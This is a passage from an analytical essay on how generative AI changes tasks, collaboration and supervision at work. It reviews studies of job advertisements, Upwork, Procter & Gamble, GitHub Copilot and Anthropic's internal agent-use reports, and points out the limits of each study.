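Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, separated the two. They sampled 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used one language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and another to assess whether current AI tools could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. Each advertisement has an exposure score from 0 to 1, in which tasks that an ordinary chatbot could speed up this much count fully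 and tasks that would need extra software count half.

A small example shows how the calculation works. Suppose that half of all advertisements are for copywriters, with a score of 0.8, and half are for event organisers, with a score of 0.2. The average is 0.5. Later, copywriters make up only 40 per cent of advertisements, and their score has fallen to 0.7 because the job now includes more client meetings. The average is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, a fall of 0.1, which divides into three parts:

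- change in the hiring mix, at the old scores: (−0.1 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = −0.06
- change in what the jobs contain, at the old mix: 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05
- overlap, because copywriting jobs became both rarer and less exposed: (−0.1) × (−0.1) = +0.01

Wang and colleagues did this for thousands of combinations of occupation, industry and seniority, using 2021 as the baseline. From the third quarter of 2023, the hiring mix accounted for 52 per cent of the change, rewritten jobs for 39.5 per cent and the overlap for 8.5 per cent. These percentages compare the size of each part regardless of its direction. Giving each occupation a fixed exposure score would therefore have missed a large part of the change.

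The hiring mix accounted for 71 per cent of the movement in senior jobs and 60 per cent in junior jobs. The rest of the movement in junior jobs was split fairly evenly between rewriting and the overlap, which means that employers often changed what they wanted juniors to do at the same time as they changed how many they sought.

Rewriting accounted for a large part of the change, but the total change was small. Average exposure fell from 0.404 before the release of ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards, which is equivalent to one task in 67 changing from one that a chatbot could speed up to one that it couldn't.

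The timing also makes it hard to attribute the fall to AI. Average exposure peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the mix of senior jobs began to shift away from exposed work that spring. Interest rates were rising, and many exposed jobs are in rate-sensitive industries such as finance and information. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis within each industry, the effect of the hiring mix shrank but did not disappear, and the effect of rewriting stayed about the same. A shift between industries is therefore unlikely to explain the rewriting, but this result doesn't show that AI caused it.

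Job advertisements also do not describe what people do once they are hired. If an advertisement no longer mentions writing reports, AI may now write them, a colleague may have taken them over, or the employer may assume that any applicant can produce one with AI. Recruiters may also have started to write advertisements with chatbots, which could change the wording without changing the job.

### New combinations of tasks in freelance work

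Freelance projects can change faster than permanent jobs because a client chooses a new set of tasks for each one. Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, sorted the tasks in Upwork posts into more than 400 types. They then compared other posts with those that involve AI, such as posts asking for AI skills or for someone to improve AI output.

AI-related posts listed slightly more tasks than other posts, 3.35 on average against 3.19. They differed more in which tasks appeared together. Chin and colleagues called a pair of tasks uncommon if it had appeared in fewer than 200 posts before the generative-AI era. Uncommon pairs made up 8.4 per cent of the pairs in an average AI-related post and 2.4 per cent in other posts. For example, some clients wanted one person to generate video with AI, edit it and add motion graphics.

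Part of this difference follows from the definition. Few clients asked for AI work before generative AI, so adding it to almost any project is likely to create an uncommon pair. A breakdown by Chin and colleagues suggests that this accounts for much of the result. The largest group of uncommon pairs combined an AI task with a traditional one. Only 2.2 to 3.4 per cent of the pairs of traditional tasks in AI-related posts were uncommon, depending on the definition of an AI task used. That is close to the rate in other posts, although the two rates weight posts differently. Clients are adding AI work to existing kinds of projects, but there is little sign that they are combining the older tasks in new ways.

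AI-related projects were also bigger. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher than those of other projects in the same category and month. Where clients paid by the hour, freelancers worked 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days, but the advertised hourly rate was only about 1.5 per cent higher. As in Denmark, the work differed much more than the hourly rate. Clients with large budgets may be more likely to want AI, so AI may not be what made the projects bigger.

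Other tasks seem to be leaving the freelance market. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, Upwork job posts for content writing, such as blog articles, fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall. Writing is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, and a likely explanation is that some clients now write their own drafts with AI. If so, the freelancer's work is now split between the AI, which writes the draft, and the client, who prompts it and decides what to publish.

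The same explanation doesn't work for every kind of freelance work. In only 43 of the 63 categories did work that was relatively common in ChatGPT lose ground on Upwork while other work gained it. Both companies have a commercial interest in concluding that AI creates demand for freelancers, though they published the figures that complicate that conclusion.

### Whether AI caused the changes or arrived in jobs that were changing anyway

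People in jobs that are already changing may be more likely to start using AI. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, tried to separate this from the effect of AI itself, using face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly conducted in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12 per cent used AI at work, ranging from under 3 per cent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to around a quarter in Luxembourg.

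The interviewers asked workers whether technology of any kind had removed some of their tasks or created new ones. AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to report lost tasks and 10 points more likely to report new ones. These differences suggest that AI removes tasks at least as often as it creates them, but some of the changes may have come from other technology, such as a new accounting system.

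Henseke therefore looked at groups of computer users, such as professionals in Denmark or clerks in Romania. His shift-share design combines how exposed the occupation is to AI with how common AI use is in the rest of the country's workforce. Neither depends on whether a particular person chose to use AI. If AI changes tasks, the gap in task change between more and less exposed occupations should be wider in countries where more people use AI.

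Suppose that 40 per cent of professionals and 10 per cent of clerks use AI in one country, and that the figures are 15 and 5 per cent in another. The gap in use is 30 points in the first country and 10 in the second, a difference of 20. If the gap in new tasks is also 10 points wider in the first country, the estimate is:

effect of AI use = extra gap in new tasks ÷ extra gap in AI use = 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5

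By this estimate, every two additional users would lead to one more worker with new tasks. The estimate would be zero if the gap in new tasks were the same in both countries. The comparison removes the effects of anything that changes an occupation equally everywhere, such as new accounting software across Europe, and anything that affects a whole country, such as a recession. It doesn't remove the effects of changes that mainly affect exposed occupations in countries where AI is popular. Remote work may be one such change, and the design became less reliable when Henseke accounted for it.

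He found no detectable effect on either new or lost tasks. For new tasks, the estimate was 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.32 either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 22 fewer to about 42 more workers with new tasks for every 100 users. The Danish figures of 8 to 17 per 100 users fall well inside this range, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The estimate for lost tasks was −0.25, which would mean that using AI makes people less likely to lose tasks, but it was also compatible with zero.

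Henseke's result is therefore a good reason not to attribute the 13- and 10-point differences to AI, but it is weak evidence that AI has no effect. The randomised Copilot trial also found no change in people's mix of tasks. Both studies mostly cover tools from 2023 and 2024, and neither could identify a specific new task such as checking an AI's draft. The Danish respondents named such tasks themselves and linked them to chatbots, so their accounts are better evidence that new tasks exist. Those accounts can't establish how much the content of jobs has changed overall.

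## Working with AI and working with colleagues

Helen used to explain to someone in IT what data she needed, and sometimes the programmer noticed that she was asking for the wrong figures. She now writes her own database queries with the assistant's help, so she no longer has those conversations.

Working alone can mean working without help or without human company. If knowledge workers always have an AI assistant, they will always have help, but they may still spend the workday speaking to nobody. By contrast, an accountant in a crowded office in 2019 had plenty of company but no help if nobody nearby understood accounts.

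*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) measured how much people talk to an AI partner and what they talk about. Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, either with another person or with an AI agent that could chat, write text and choose images. People with an AI partner sent 56 per cent more messages than people with a human partner, and a larger share of those messages were instructions and suggestions. Human pairs devoted a 23 per cent larger share of their messages to rapport, concern and other social matters.

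People with an AI partner also produced 50 per cent more ads per worker than people in human pairs, but each pair still made about a third more ads in total than one person with an AI. The human-AI teams wrote better text, and the human pairs chose better images. When Ju and Aral ran the ads on the social network X, the two sets performed about equally well overall.

### Replacing a teammate at Procter & Gamble

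The most direct test of whether AI can stand in for a colleague took place at Procter & Gamble, a large consumer-goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in the journal Organization Science in 2026, covers 791 employees who attended one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. They worked on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. Each person or pair came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal.

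The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Partners worked over video calls, and most did not know each other. Participants with AI used a GPT-4 tool and received an hour's training. Expert evaluators scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had produced them or how.

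| | Proposals | Quality compared with working alone without AI | Proposals in the top tenth (%) | Extra rise in positive emotions (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8 | – |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +6.3% | 9.5 | 0.27 |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +9.6% | 7.7 | 0.46 |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +10.2% | 15.0 | 0.64 |

One person with AI produced work that was, on average, at least as good as that of two people working together without it. Having a colleague improved the work of people without AI but made almost no difference to the average quality for people who had it. This is good evidence that AI can replace the second person when a company only wants a decent first proposal.

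The researchers also estimated how much of AI's benefit came from doing what a teammate would have done. In standard deviations, a measure of how widely the marks vary, AI improved the work of individuals by 0.37 and that of pairs by about 0.15. If the gain to pairs represents everything AI offers apart from companionship in thinking, the rest is a substitute for a colleague:

share of the gain that replaces a colleague = (0.37 − 0.15) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.6

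The researchers call this split indicative. Another possible explanation is that a second source of ideas adds less than the first, whether it is a person or an AI. A third person might also have added only 0.15 to a pair, but the experiment had no groups of three people.

Pairs with AI look better on outstanding proposals, with 15 per cent in the top tenth against 7.7 per cent for individuals with AI. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also compares two people's work with one person's. If two employees with AI had worked separately, the chance that at least one of them would reach the top tenth is:

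1 − (1 − 0.077)² = 0.148

That is practically the same as for a pair working together, and the company would have two proposals to choose from. Someone would still have to recognise the better one, and AI users were worse at this kind of choice. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people with AI, whether or not they had a partner. The ideas AI users chose were still better, because all five of their ideas tended to be better.

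AI also changed the mix of technical and commercial ideas. When working alone without AI, research staff leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards marketing ones. This difference disappeared with AI. Pairs without AI tended to produce either clearly technical or commercial proposals, perhaps because one partner prevailed, while pairs with AI more often produced proposals between the two. Employees who rarely worked on new products did about as well alone with AI as pairs that included someone who regularly worked on them.

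This suggests that AI can help people rely less on specialists, at least for a first draft. But the evaluators found no significant differences in the proposals' feasibility. A marketer whose proposal has the right balance of technical detail may still need an engineer to say whether the factory can make the product.

People working alone with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement than people in pairs without it, and their anxiety, frustration and distress fell. Those who had both a colleague and AI reported the largest rise in positive emotions. These results are limited evidence about companionship, because none of the questions measured loneliness or a sense of belonging. The participants had also signed up for a programme to learn about generative AI, so its novelty may have made the day more enjoyable.

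A one-day exercise cannot test much of what colleagues do for each other. The work ended when participants submitted their proposals, so nobody had to fix a failed prototype, remember why the company had rejected a similar idea or persuade another department to pay for it. The teammates were also strangers on a video call, which makes them a weak standard for comparison. People who had worked together for years might have gained more from each other, or they might have argued less and missed more.

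The experiment also had no condition where the AI worked alone. In many proposals, over three-quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the AI. Participants may have shaped those sentences through careful prompting, but without AI-only proposals for comparison, we can't tell how much the participants contributed.

### Developers with free access to Copilot

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, followed people at work for much longer. They studied developers on the website GitHub who work on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. In June 2022, GitHub began to charge for its coding assistant, Copilot, but gave it free to maintainers of the most important projects. GitHub used a secret ranking with a cut-off to decide who qualified.

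Developers who only just qualified should be very similar to those who only just missed out, so comparing the two groups works much like a small randomised trial. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. GitHub kept the formula secret, so developers could not easily push themselves over the cut-off.

The full dataset covers 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024. The main first-year analysis starts from 50,032 of them, and the estimates come from those near the cut-off. Hoffmann and colleagues sorted everything the developers did publicly on GitHub into coding, project management (such as handling bug reports and reviewing other people's changes) and other activities.

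| Share of a developer's recorded activities | Without free access | Change in percentage points | Change relative to the starting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | About 44% | +5.4 | +12.4% |
| Project management | About 40% | −10.0 | −24.9% |

The last two columns describe the same changes, and summaries often give only the larger numbers. Eastwood writes in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* that developers increased the proportion of their time spent on coding by 12.4 per cent. Coding's share rose from 44 to about 49 per cent, though a reader could easily conclude that it rose to 56. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated these shares from counts of recorded actions, not from time, so uploading code that took a week to write may count the same as closing a bug report in a minute.

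Developers with free access also worked more independently, which Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, described to Eastwood as a "retreat away from teamwork". They uploaded more code directly and made fewer "pull requests", which ask someone else to accept a change. They asked for fewer reviews and assigned fewer problems to other people. Their projects had 17 fewer collaborators, a drop of 79 per cent from the 22 that were typical without free access.

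The drop doesn't mean developers dealt with 79 per cent fewer people. Those with free access tried about 15 more projects that were new to them, and someone who moves between many small projects may meet as many people as someone who stays in a large one. Hoffmann and colleagues also could not see private projects or conversations outside GitHub.

The size of the effects is a bigger problem. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot only from about 10 to 16 per cent, partly because GitHub did not tell people that they qualified. If the 10-point fall in project management came only from the extra 6 per cent, each of them would have had to reduce its share of their activities by more than 160 percentage points, which is impossible. Even if all 16 per cent had started from the average share of 40 per cent and given up project management altogether, the overall fall would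 have been only 6.4 points (0.16 × 40).

Something besides Copilot, such as other differences between developers on either side of the cut-off, therefore probably explains part of the gap. Hoffmann and colleagues found no sign that anyone had manipulated the ranking, and other statistical methods showed the same shift from project management to coding. A shift in this direction is plausible, since a developer who can solve a problem with Copilot has less reason to ask for help, but the estimate of its size is much less reliable. The effects fell to less than a third of their peak by the second year.

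### Questions that used to go to colleagues

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and asked about their colleagues. The staff estimated that they used Claude in 59 per cent of their daily work, far more than most office workers use AI. Many now took their questions to Claude first, including one employee who took 80 to 90 per cent of them there. Another said that Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80 per cent, but that the remaining 20 per cent was crucial.

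These percentages can exaggerate the loss of contact, because people ask more questions when answers are easy to get. Suppose an engineer used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 30 in total, 85 per cent of them to Claude. The engineer still asks colleagues four or five, about half as many as before.

About half of the staff said they collaborated with their team as much as before. Others said they worked more with Claude than with any colleague. Some were glad not to take up other people's time, while others missed being needed. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but said the junior staff got better answers and learned faster.

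AI can also bring people together. One engineer said that building something, scheduling meetings and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but could now be done in a working session of a couple of hours, with colleagues there to comment.

The people who agreed to take part may have had unusually strong views, their answers were not anonymous, and their employer sells Claude. Anthropic also did not measure how often people spoke to each other. Still, about half reported no change, even in a company where people used AI for most of their work. In the Copilot office trial, where people used AI much less, time in meetings did not change either.

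### Interruptions, mentoring and shared knowledge

When a junior employee asks a senior colleague a question, both spend time on it. If an assistant can answer it instead, the senior colleague avoids an interruption and the junior employee doesn't have to wait or worry about looking incompetent. These gains are largest for routine questions with clear answers. An ideal assistant would handle those and leave the more valuable conversations to people.

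A recent experiment suggests that people may not divide their questions this way. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 knowledge workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI and to rate, on a five-point scale, how willing they would be to seek a colleague's help. AI lowered the average rating by 0.24 points. The fall was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and the 0.12-point fall for looking up information was too small to distinguish from chance.

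One likely reason is that people were already reluctant to bother colleagues with questions they could look up, so AI had fewer of those conversations to replace. If people behave as they said they would, AI will prevent fewer interruptions than its advocates expect and replace more of the discussions in which colleagues contribute different ideas. But the participants were reacting to imaginary colleagues and tasks, so they may well behave differently at work.

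Losing those discussions could make a company's ideas more alike. At Procter & Gamble, proposals written with AI were more alike than those written without it, though their average quality was higher. Ju and Aral found the same with advertisements. A company that wants varied ideas therefore has reason to keep people talking to each other.

When workers ask their colleagues fewer questions, people who had no part in that decision can lose out. If an employee asks IT for a query, the programmer may notice that three other departments want the same figures and build one report for all of them. If each department asks an AI assistant privately, nobody notices the overlap. Similarly, a senior engineer learns what new staff find difficult from the questions they ask. A worker who turns to AI saves time immediately, while the colleagues who would have learned something may never know what they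 missed. Workers could therefore consult one another too little, even if each makes a sensible choice for themselves.

Making AI use visible might help. In Chow and colleagues' scenarios, people were 0.31 points more willing to seek help if they used AI in a workspace colleagues could see than if they used it privately. Some said their colleagues would already know the background and could see that they had tried to solve the problem. But a visible workspace also lets managers watch what staff ask, and workers who fear looking lazy may prefer to ask elsewhere.

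Requiring people to use AI together seems less promising. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 388 employees of a large American retailer, all of whom had the same AI tool. Pairs who had to follow a set procedure for using the tool together produced far fewer documents, with lower quality, than pairs who could use it as they liked. The experiment tested only one procedure, so it doesn't show that sharing an assistant is a bad idea in general, but it suggests that employers can't preserve useful collaboration simply by making two people share a chatbot.

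## From assisting a person to being supervised by one

Two colleagues who share a chatbot still do the work themselves. With an agent, a person hands over a whole task and comes back when it is finished. The claim that people direct the work, by setting the goals and judging the results, therefore has to hold even in jobs where people no longer do most of the tasks.

### From a suggestion to several agents

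The way Helen produces her commentary on the monthly accounts could change in four steps. At first she writes it herself and the software suggests the next few words. Later she asks the software for a draft and edits it. Then she asks an agent for the finished report, and it retrieves the figures, compares them with the budget and writes the text. Finally, she has ten agents doing this for ten departments at once.

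| Step | What Helen specifies | What she chooses | What she checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Nothing extra, since she is already writing | Whether to accept each phrase | Each phrase as it appears |
| Draft | The topic and the facts to include | Which sentences to keep | The whole text against the accounts |
| Whole task | The goal, the sources and any limits | Whether to accept the report | The result, and perhaps some of the steps behind it |
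| Several agents | Standing instructions for all ten | Which reports need her attention | A sample, or a list of warnings |

Helen is responsible for the result at every step. If a report gives the wrong profit, the finance director will ask her about it, even if an AI wrote it. When she writes the report herself, she knows where the profit figure came from, but when she supervises ten agents, she may never have seen the figure.

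"Assistant" stops being the right word when Helen hands over a whole task, because she no longer does it herself, although in everyday English a human assistant may book an entire trip alone. Her control over the work changes more when she uses several agents. She can reject a finished report she has read, but if she reads only a tenth of the reports, she controls the rest only through the instructions she wrote beforehand. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. Helen's agents are far from fully autonomous, but the same reasoning applies to reports that nobody reads.

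In August 2025, even heavy users mostly kept control of each task. More than half of the Anthropic engineers and researchers the company surveyed said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They handed over tasks that were easy to verify, low-stakes or dull, and kept design decisions that depended on knowing the organisation. But they were delegating more over time. Claude Code was completing about 20 actions before it needed a person's input, up from about 10 six months earlier. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute.

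In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface, which lets a company's own software call the model, was automation, compared with about 50 per cent of use on the Claude.ai website. Two months later, 52 per cent of Claude conversations counted as augmentation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. These figures are shares of usage, so a program that processes thousands of invoices can account for more usage than a whole department of people who chat with Claude.

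### Agent hours and employee hours

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of people working with several agents. The researchers work for Anthropic and used its employment records, usage logs, calendars and staff surveys, as well as 17 interviews. They found that by August 2026, agents in employees' interactive sessions were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked.

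*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers counted agent hours. They included the time an agent spends generating text and using tools, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. They also counted the hours of any sub-agents it gives work to. The researchers assumed that each employee works 40 hours a week, so a ratio of six to one means 240 agent hours per employee. A week has only 168 hours, so the average employee must have had more than one agent or sub-agent running at a time, even if they ran day and night. The ratio was 19 to 1 in the research organisation, so it was below six to one in the rest of the company taken together.

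The ratio measures how long agents run, so it does not show that they did six-sevenths of the work. An agent may do in an hour what would take a person a week, or produce nothing usable. One request that sets ten sub-agents running for an hour adds ten hours to the total, even if the employee wrote it in two minutes.

Press accounts disagree about when agent hours overtook human hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (2026) gives March 2026, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, gives May. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the March date counts both agents that run on their own and those that employees direct. The six-to-one ratio covers only directed agents. May could be when directed agents alone passed human hours, since that would have happened later.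 Because the March crossover and the six-to-one ratio count different sets of agents, they can't be compared to measure growth from March to August.

Engineers also each submitted about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. To separate the effect of agents from the company's rapid growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, and found that output rose after adoption. They acknowledge that the timing of adoption was not random. Starting a large project, for example, might lead an engineer to adopt agents and write more code in the same month.

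They also checked whether quality fell by comparing each person's agent-written code with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The agent-written code was no more likely to be deleted or reversed within 90 days. This is some reason to trust the agents' work, but engineers may have given them the easier changes, and some faults may take longer than 90 days to appear.

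### Why attention limits what agents produce

Agents spent about 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck for what agents produce.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to produce a result, and Helen needs five minutes to check it and give the next instruction:

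agents one person can keep busy = (agent's time + person's time) ÷ person's time = (20 + 5) ÷ 5 = 5

With five agents, Helen has no spare time and gets 12 results an hour. If a new model cuts each agent's time per result from 20 minutes to five, she can keep only two agents busy and still gets 12 results an hour. Once she is fully occupied, a faster agent helps only if it also reduces the time she spends on each result or makes each result worth more.

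The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it seems, though. If Helen starts 20 of the original agents, she reaches each one once every 100 minutes. Each agent runs for 20 of those minutes and spends the other 80 waiting for her or under her review. She still gets 12 results an hour, as she did with five agents. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Idle agents cost very little compared with idle employees, who still draw a salary.

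The amount of text that agents produce is better evidence. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They assumed that a token, the unit of text a model produces, equals 0.75 words, and that people read 250 words a minute:

hours of reading = tokens × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60

For engineers, this comes to about 8.5 million tokens and 424 hours. The table uses the estimates Hochstein takes from the study and adds how much of the output a person could read in one eight-hour day each week.

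| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week (%) | Share readable in 8 hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30 | 67 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65 | 31 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108 | 19 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060 | 2 |

Reading time is only a rough measure of how long checking takes. Engineers can run tests on code without reading every line, and much of what an agent writes along the way doesn't matter once the task is done. But an accountant can read "sales rose 4 per cent" in a second and need ten minutes to confirm it. However long checking takes, engineers can read only a small fraction of the output, and finance staff could read all of it only by giving up the rest of their job. Both groups have to check a sample, delegate the checking or trust the agents.

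Sampling measures how reliable the agents are, but it leaves most of their mistakes in place. Suppose Helen's agents produce 200 reports and ten contain an error. If she checks 20 at random, she should expect to find one error and miss nine. She also has about a one-in-three chance of finding none and concluding that the reports are all correct.

Anthropic's staff have set up agents to review other agents' output and to sort the requests that agents send to people. A second agent that caught eight of the ten errors would greatly help Helen. But if it relied on the same outdated price list as the first agent, it would probably miss any error the list caused.

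Trusting an agent is reasonable when it has a good record on similar tasks and a mistake would do little harm. The engineers in 2025 used these criteria to decide what to hand over. Trusting it with unfamiliar work is riskier. One security engineer told Anthropic that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a problem only someone with experience would have spotted. Peter McCrory made a similar point in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Claude can summarize research in minutes, but the summary's value depends on how well the user can evaluate it, and Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks.

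People would therefore benefit from saving their attention for the hardest and riskiest work, but agents do little to help them identify which work that is. An engineer at Anthropic compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they ask for help with a bleeding finger.

### Managing agents as part of the job

Managing agents takes up a growing share of what Anthropic's employees do with Claude. This "meta-work", as Wilmers and colleagues call it, includes writing standing instructions, planning jobs for several agents and building dashboards to monitor them. It rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026, and was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29 per cent.

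The 22 per cent is a share of sessions, because the researchers had software classify a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. The Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, describes it as a share of employees' time. If somebody spends three hours building a dashboard in one session and two minutes in each of nine others, meta-work makes up 10 per cent of the sessions but 91 per cent of the time. The share of working time could therefore be much higher or lower than 22 per cent. Some of the increase may also be temporary, because a team needs to build a dashboard only once.

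For some employees, managing agents has replaced their original job. A product design team used to write short texts for Anthropic's website, such as greetings to users. In spring 2026 the team began using AI for this, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that employees with at least a year at the company were 50 per cent more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. In separate interviews by Anthropic, people from the general workforce expected to oversee AI systems one day but wanted to keep the tasks that define their professional identity.

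The median employee at Anthropic spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year ago, equivalent to 12 hours a week instead of ten. A plausible explanation is that agents have taken over routine work and left people with more decisions to discuss. But the company also tripled in size in that time, and larger companies tend to need more meetings. Meeting time rose by 16 per cent even among technical staff who manage nobody, so hiring more non-technical staff can't be the whole explanation, but growth could also have given engineers more colleagues to coordinate with. The study can't show how much agents contributed to the increase.

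Employees also adapt to the agents by changing where they talk. The study describes private work in direct messages and unlogged meetings as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged" in a workplace that relies heavily on AI. People still set the goals, but they are expected to discuss them where agents can find the record.

### What Anthropic's customers describe

In November 2026 Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory published *Working with AI*, which is unrelated to the Microsoft study of Copilot conversations with the same title. They conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and start-ups. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, they picked the companies for variety, so the numbers can't be generalized to the whole economy. The interviews are more useful for showing how a person's role changes under different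 kinds of AI adoption.

In top-down automation, managers choose a process and deploy AI to speed it up. One company introduced an agent that checks documents against its approval rules. Managers hoped to double the reviewers' output, and cut the number they planned to hire by more than 90 per cent (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*). But some reviewers now finished a document in two minutes while others still took more than ten, and managers struggled to persuade people to accept twice the workload. They considered offering gift cards as an incentive. These details come from Huxiu's long Chinese account of the interviews, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026).

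Projects to automate experts' work often depend on those same experts to write the instructions and judge the output. One employee compared helping with such a project to building their own coffin. The software may also monitor workers. At one company, a supervisor began each day with an AI-generated report on employees' workload and error rates, and could question anyone whose pace had dropped in a particular hour. An engineering executive said people now have to make their work clear to the boss's agent as well as to the boss.

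At least from the employee's point of view, this is direct evidence against the idea that workers will direct AI. A person is still in charge, but it is the supervisor, who decides what to do with the report, and not the worker under review. People who say that humans will supervise AI need to specify which humans. The interviews show that AI monitoring exists, but not how common it is.

In bottom-up experimentation, employees find their own uses for AI. A quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed used Claude to build software that monitors filtration rates. The researchers could categorise around 100 pieces of AI-built software, and 80 per cent of these automated tasks people had done by hand. These employees chose the problem and the tool, which fits the forecast's picture of a person in charge. Maintaining the software is harder, though. An operations director at a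 large law firm dropped a plan for a home-made recruitment dashboard because ready-made software cost only 30 to 100 dollars a month and included maintenance.

Experiments can also use up other people's attention, because an AI-written request may take one minute to produce and ten to read. At one company, staff spoke of "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that a keen user had sent to the IT team.

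Some employees hid how they used AI, either to keep an advantage or to keep the time it saved. One executive complained that staff would not reveal how much time AI saved because they wanted to spend ten hours a week walking their dogs. Employees had some reason for secrecy. Huxiu reports that, among uses with a described benefit, 55 per cent increased the company's output and 19 per cent cut its costs, while only 7 per cent directly benefited employees and just 1 per cent gave them more rest.

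Interviewees rated AI uses highest when companies also reorganised the work. Some companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester, so that one person could take a product from idea to release. Others chose to "shift people's jobs toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish" (quoted in Cawley, 2026). At a construction company, project managers used to phone every site each morning and compile a daily report for clients. An agent now does this, and the managers spend the time talking to clients about more important problems.

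These interviews don't establish that reorganising makes AI more valuable. The same interviewees rated the value of each use and described the changes around it, and someone who has just restructured a department has reason to call it a success. Companies may also reorganise only around uses that have already proved their worth. The obstacles the interviewees describe are easier to believe because they are specific. For example, an equipment maker could easily have AI translate its product's interface into ten languages, but gave up the feature because it had no customer-service staff who spoke them.

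### Criticism and independent evidence

Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the workforce study. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said it was written from the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares", and that outside auditors had not assessed it. The newspaper reported that Anthropic could list on the stock market as early as November. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the description of people as a bottleneck "such a strange way to put it", and said it was shortsighted to shift work to AI while hiring fewer beginners.

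Anthropic sells agents, and that commercial interest may affect which figures it publishes and how it describes them, even if the logs are accurate. The number of agent hours makes its product look good, and the word "bottleneck" implies that the product is faster than its users. Anthropic released no raw data, so outsiders can't recalculate the results. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to let independent evaluators verify some of its internal measurements, including how well it oversees its agents. That would help to establish whether people are really supervising the agents, but not whether agents caused the changes in jobs.

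Anthropic is also an unusual employer. Its staff build the product, and one of them described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. A company that pays for every token may be less willing to let agents run for as long.

Independent studies support the finding that supervision takes a lot of attention. Employees in the Berkeley study juggled several agents at once, scientists in Google's survey used part of the time AI saved them to check its work, and Danish workers listed reviewing AI output among their new tasks.

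A fivefold rise in output has much less support. The trials of coding assistants found far smaller gains, although they tested older tools. The median respondent in METR's survey reported at most a doubling in the value of their work. Anthropic's figure also counts code changes, which agents can easily multiply.

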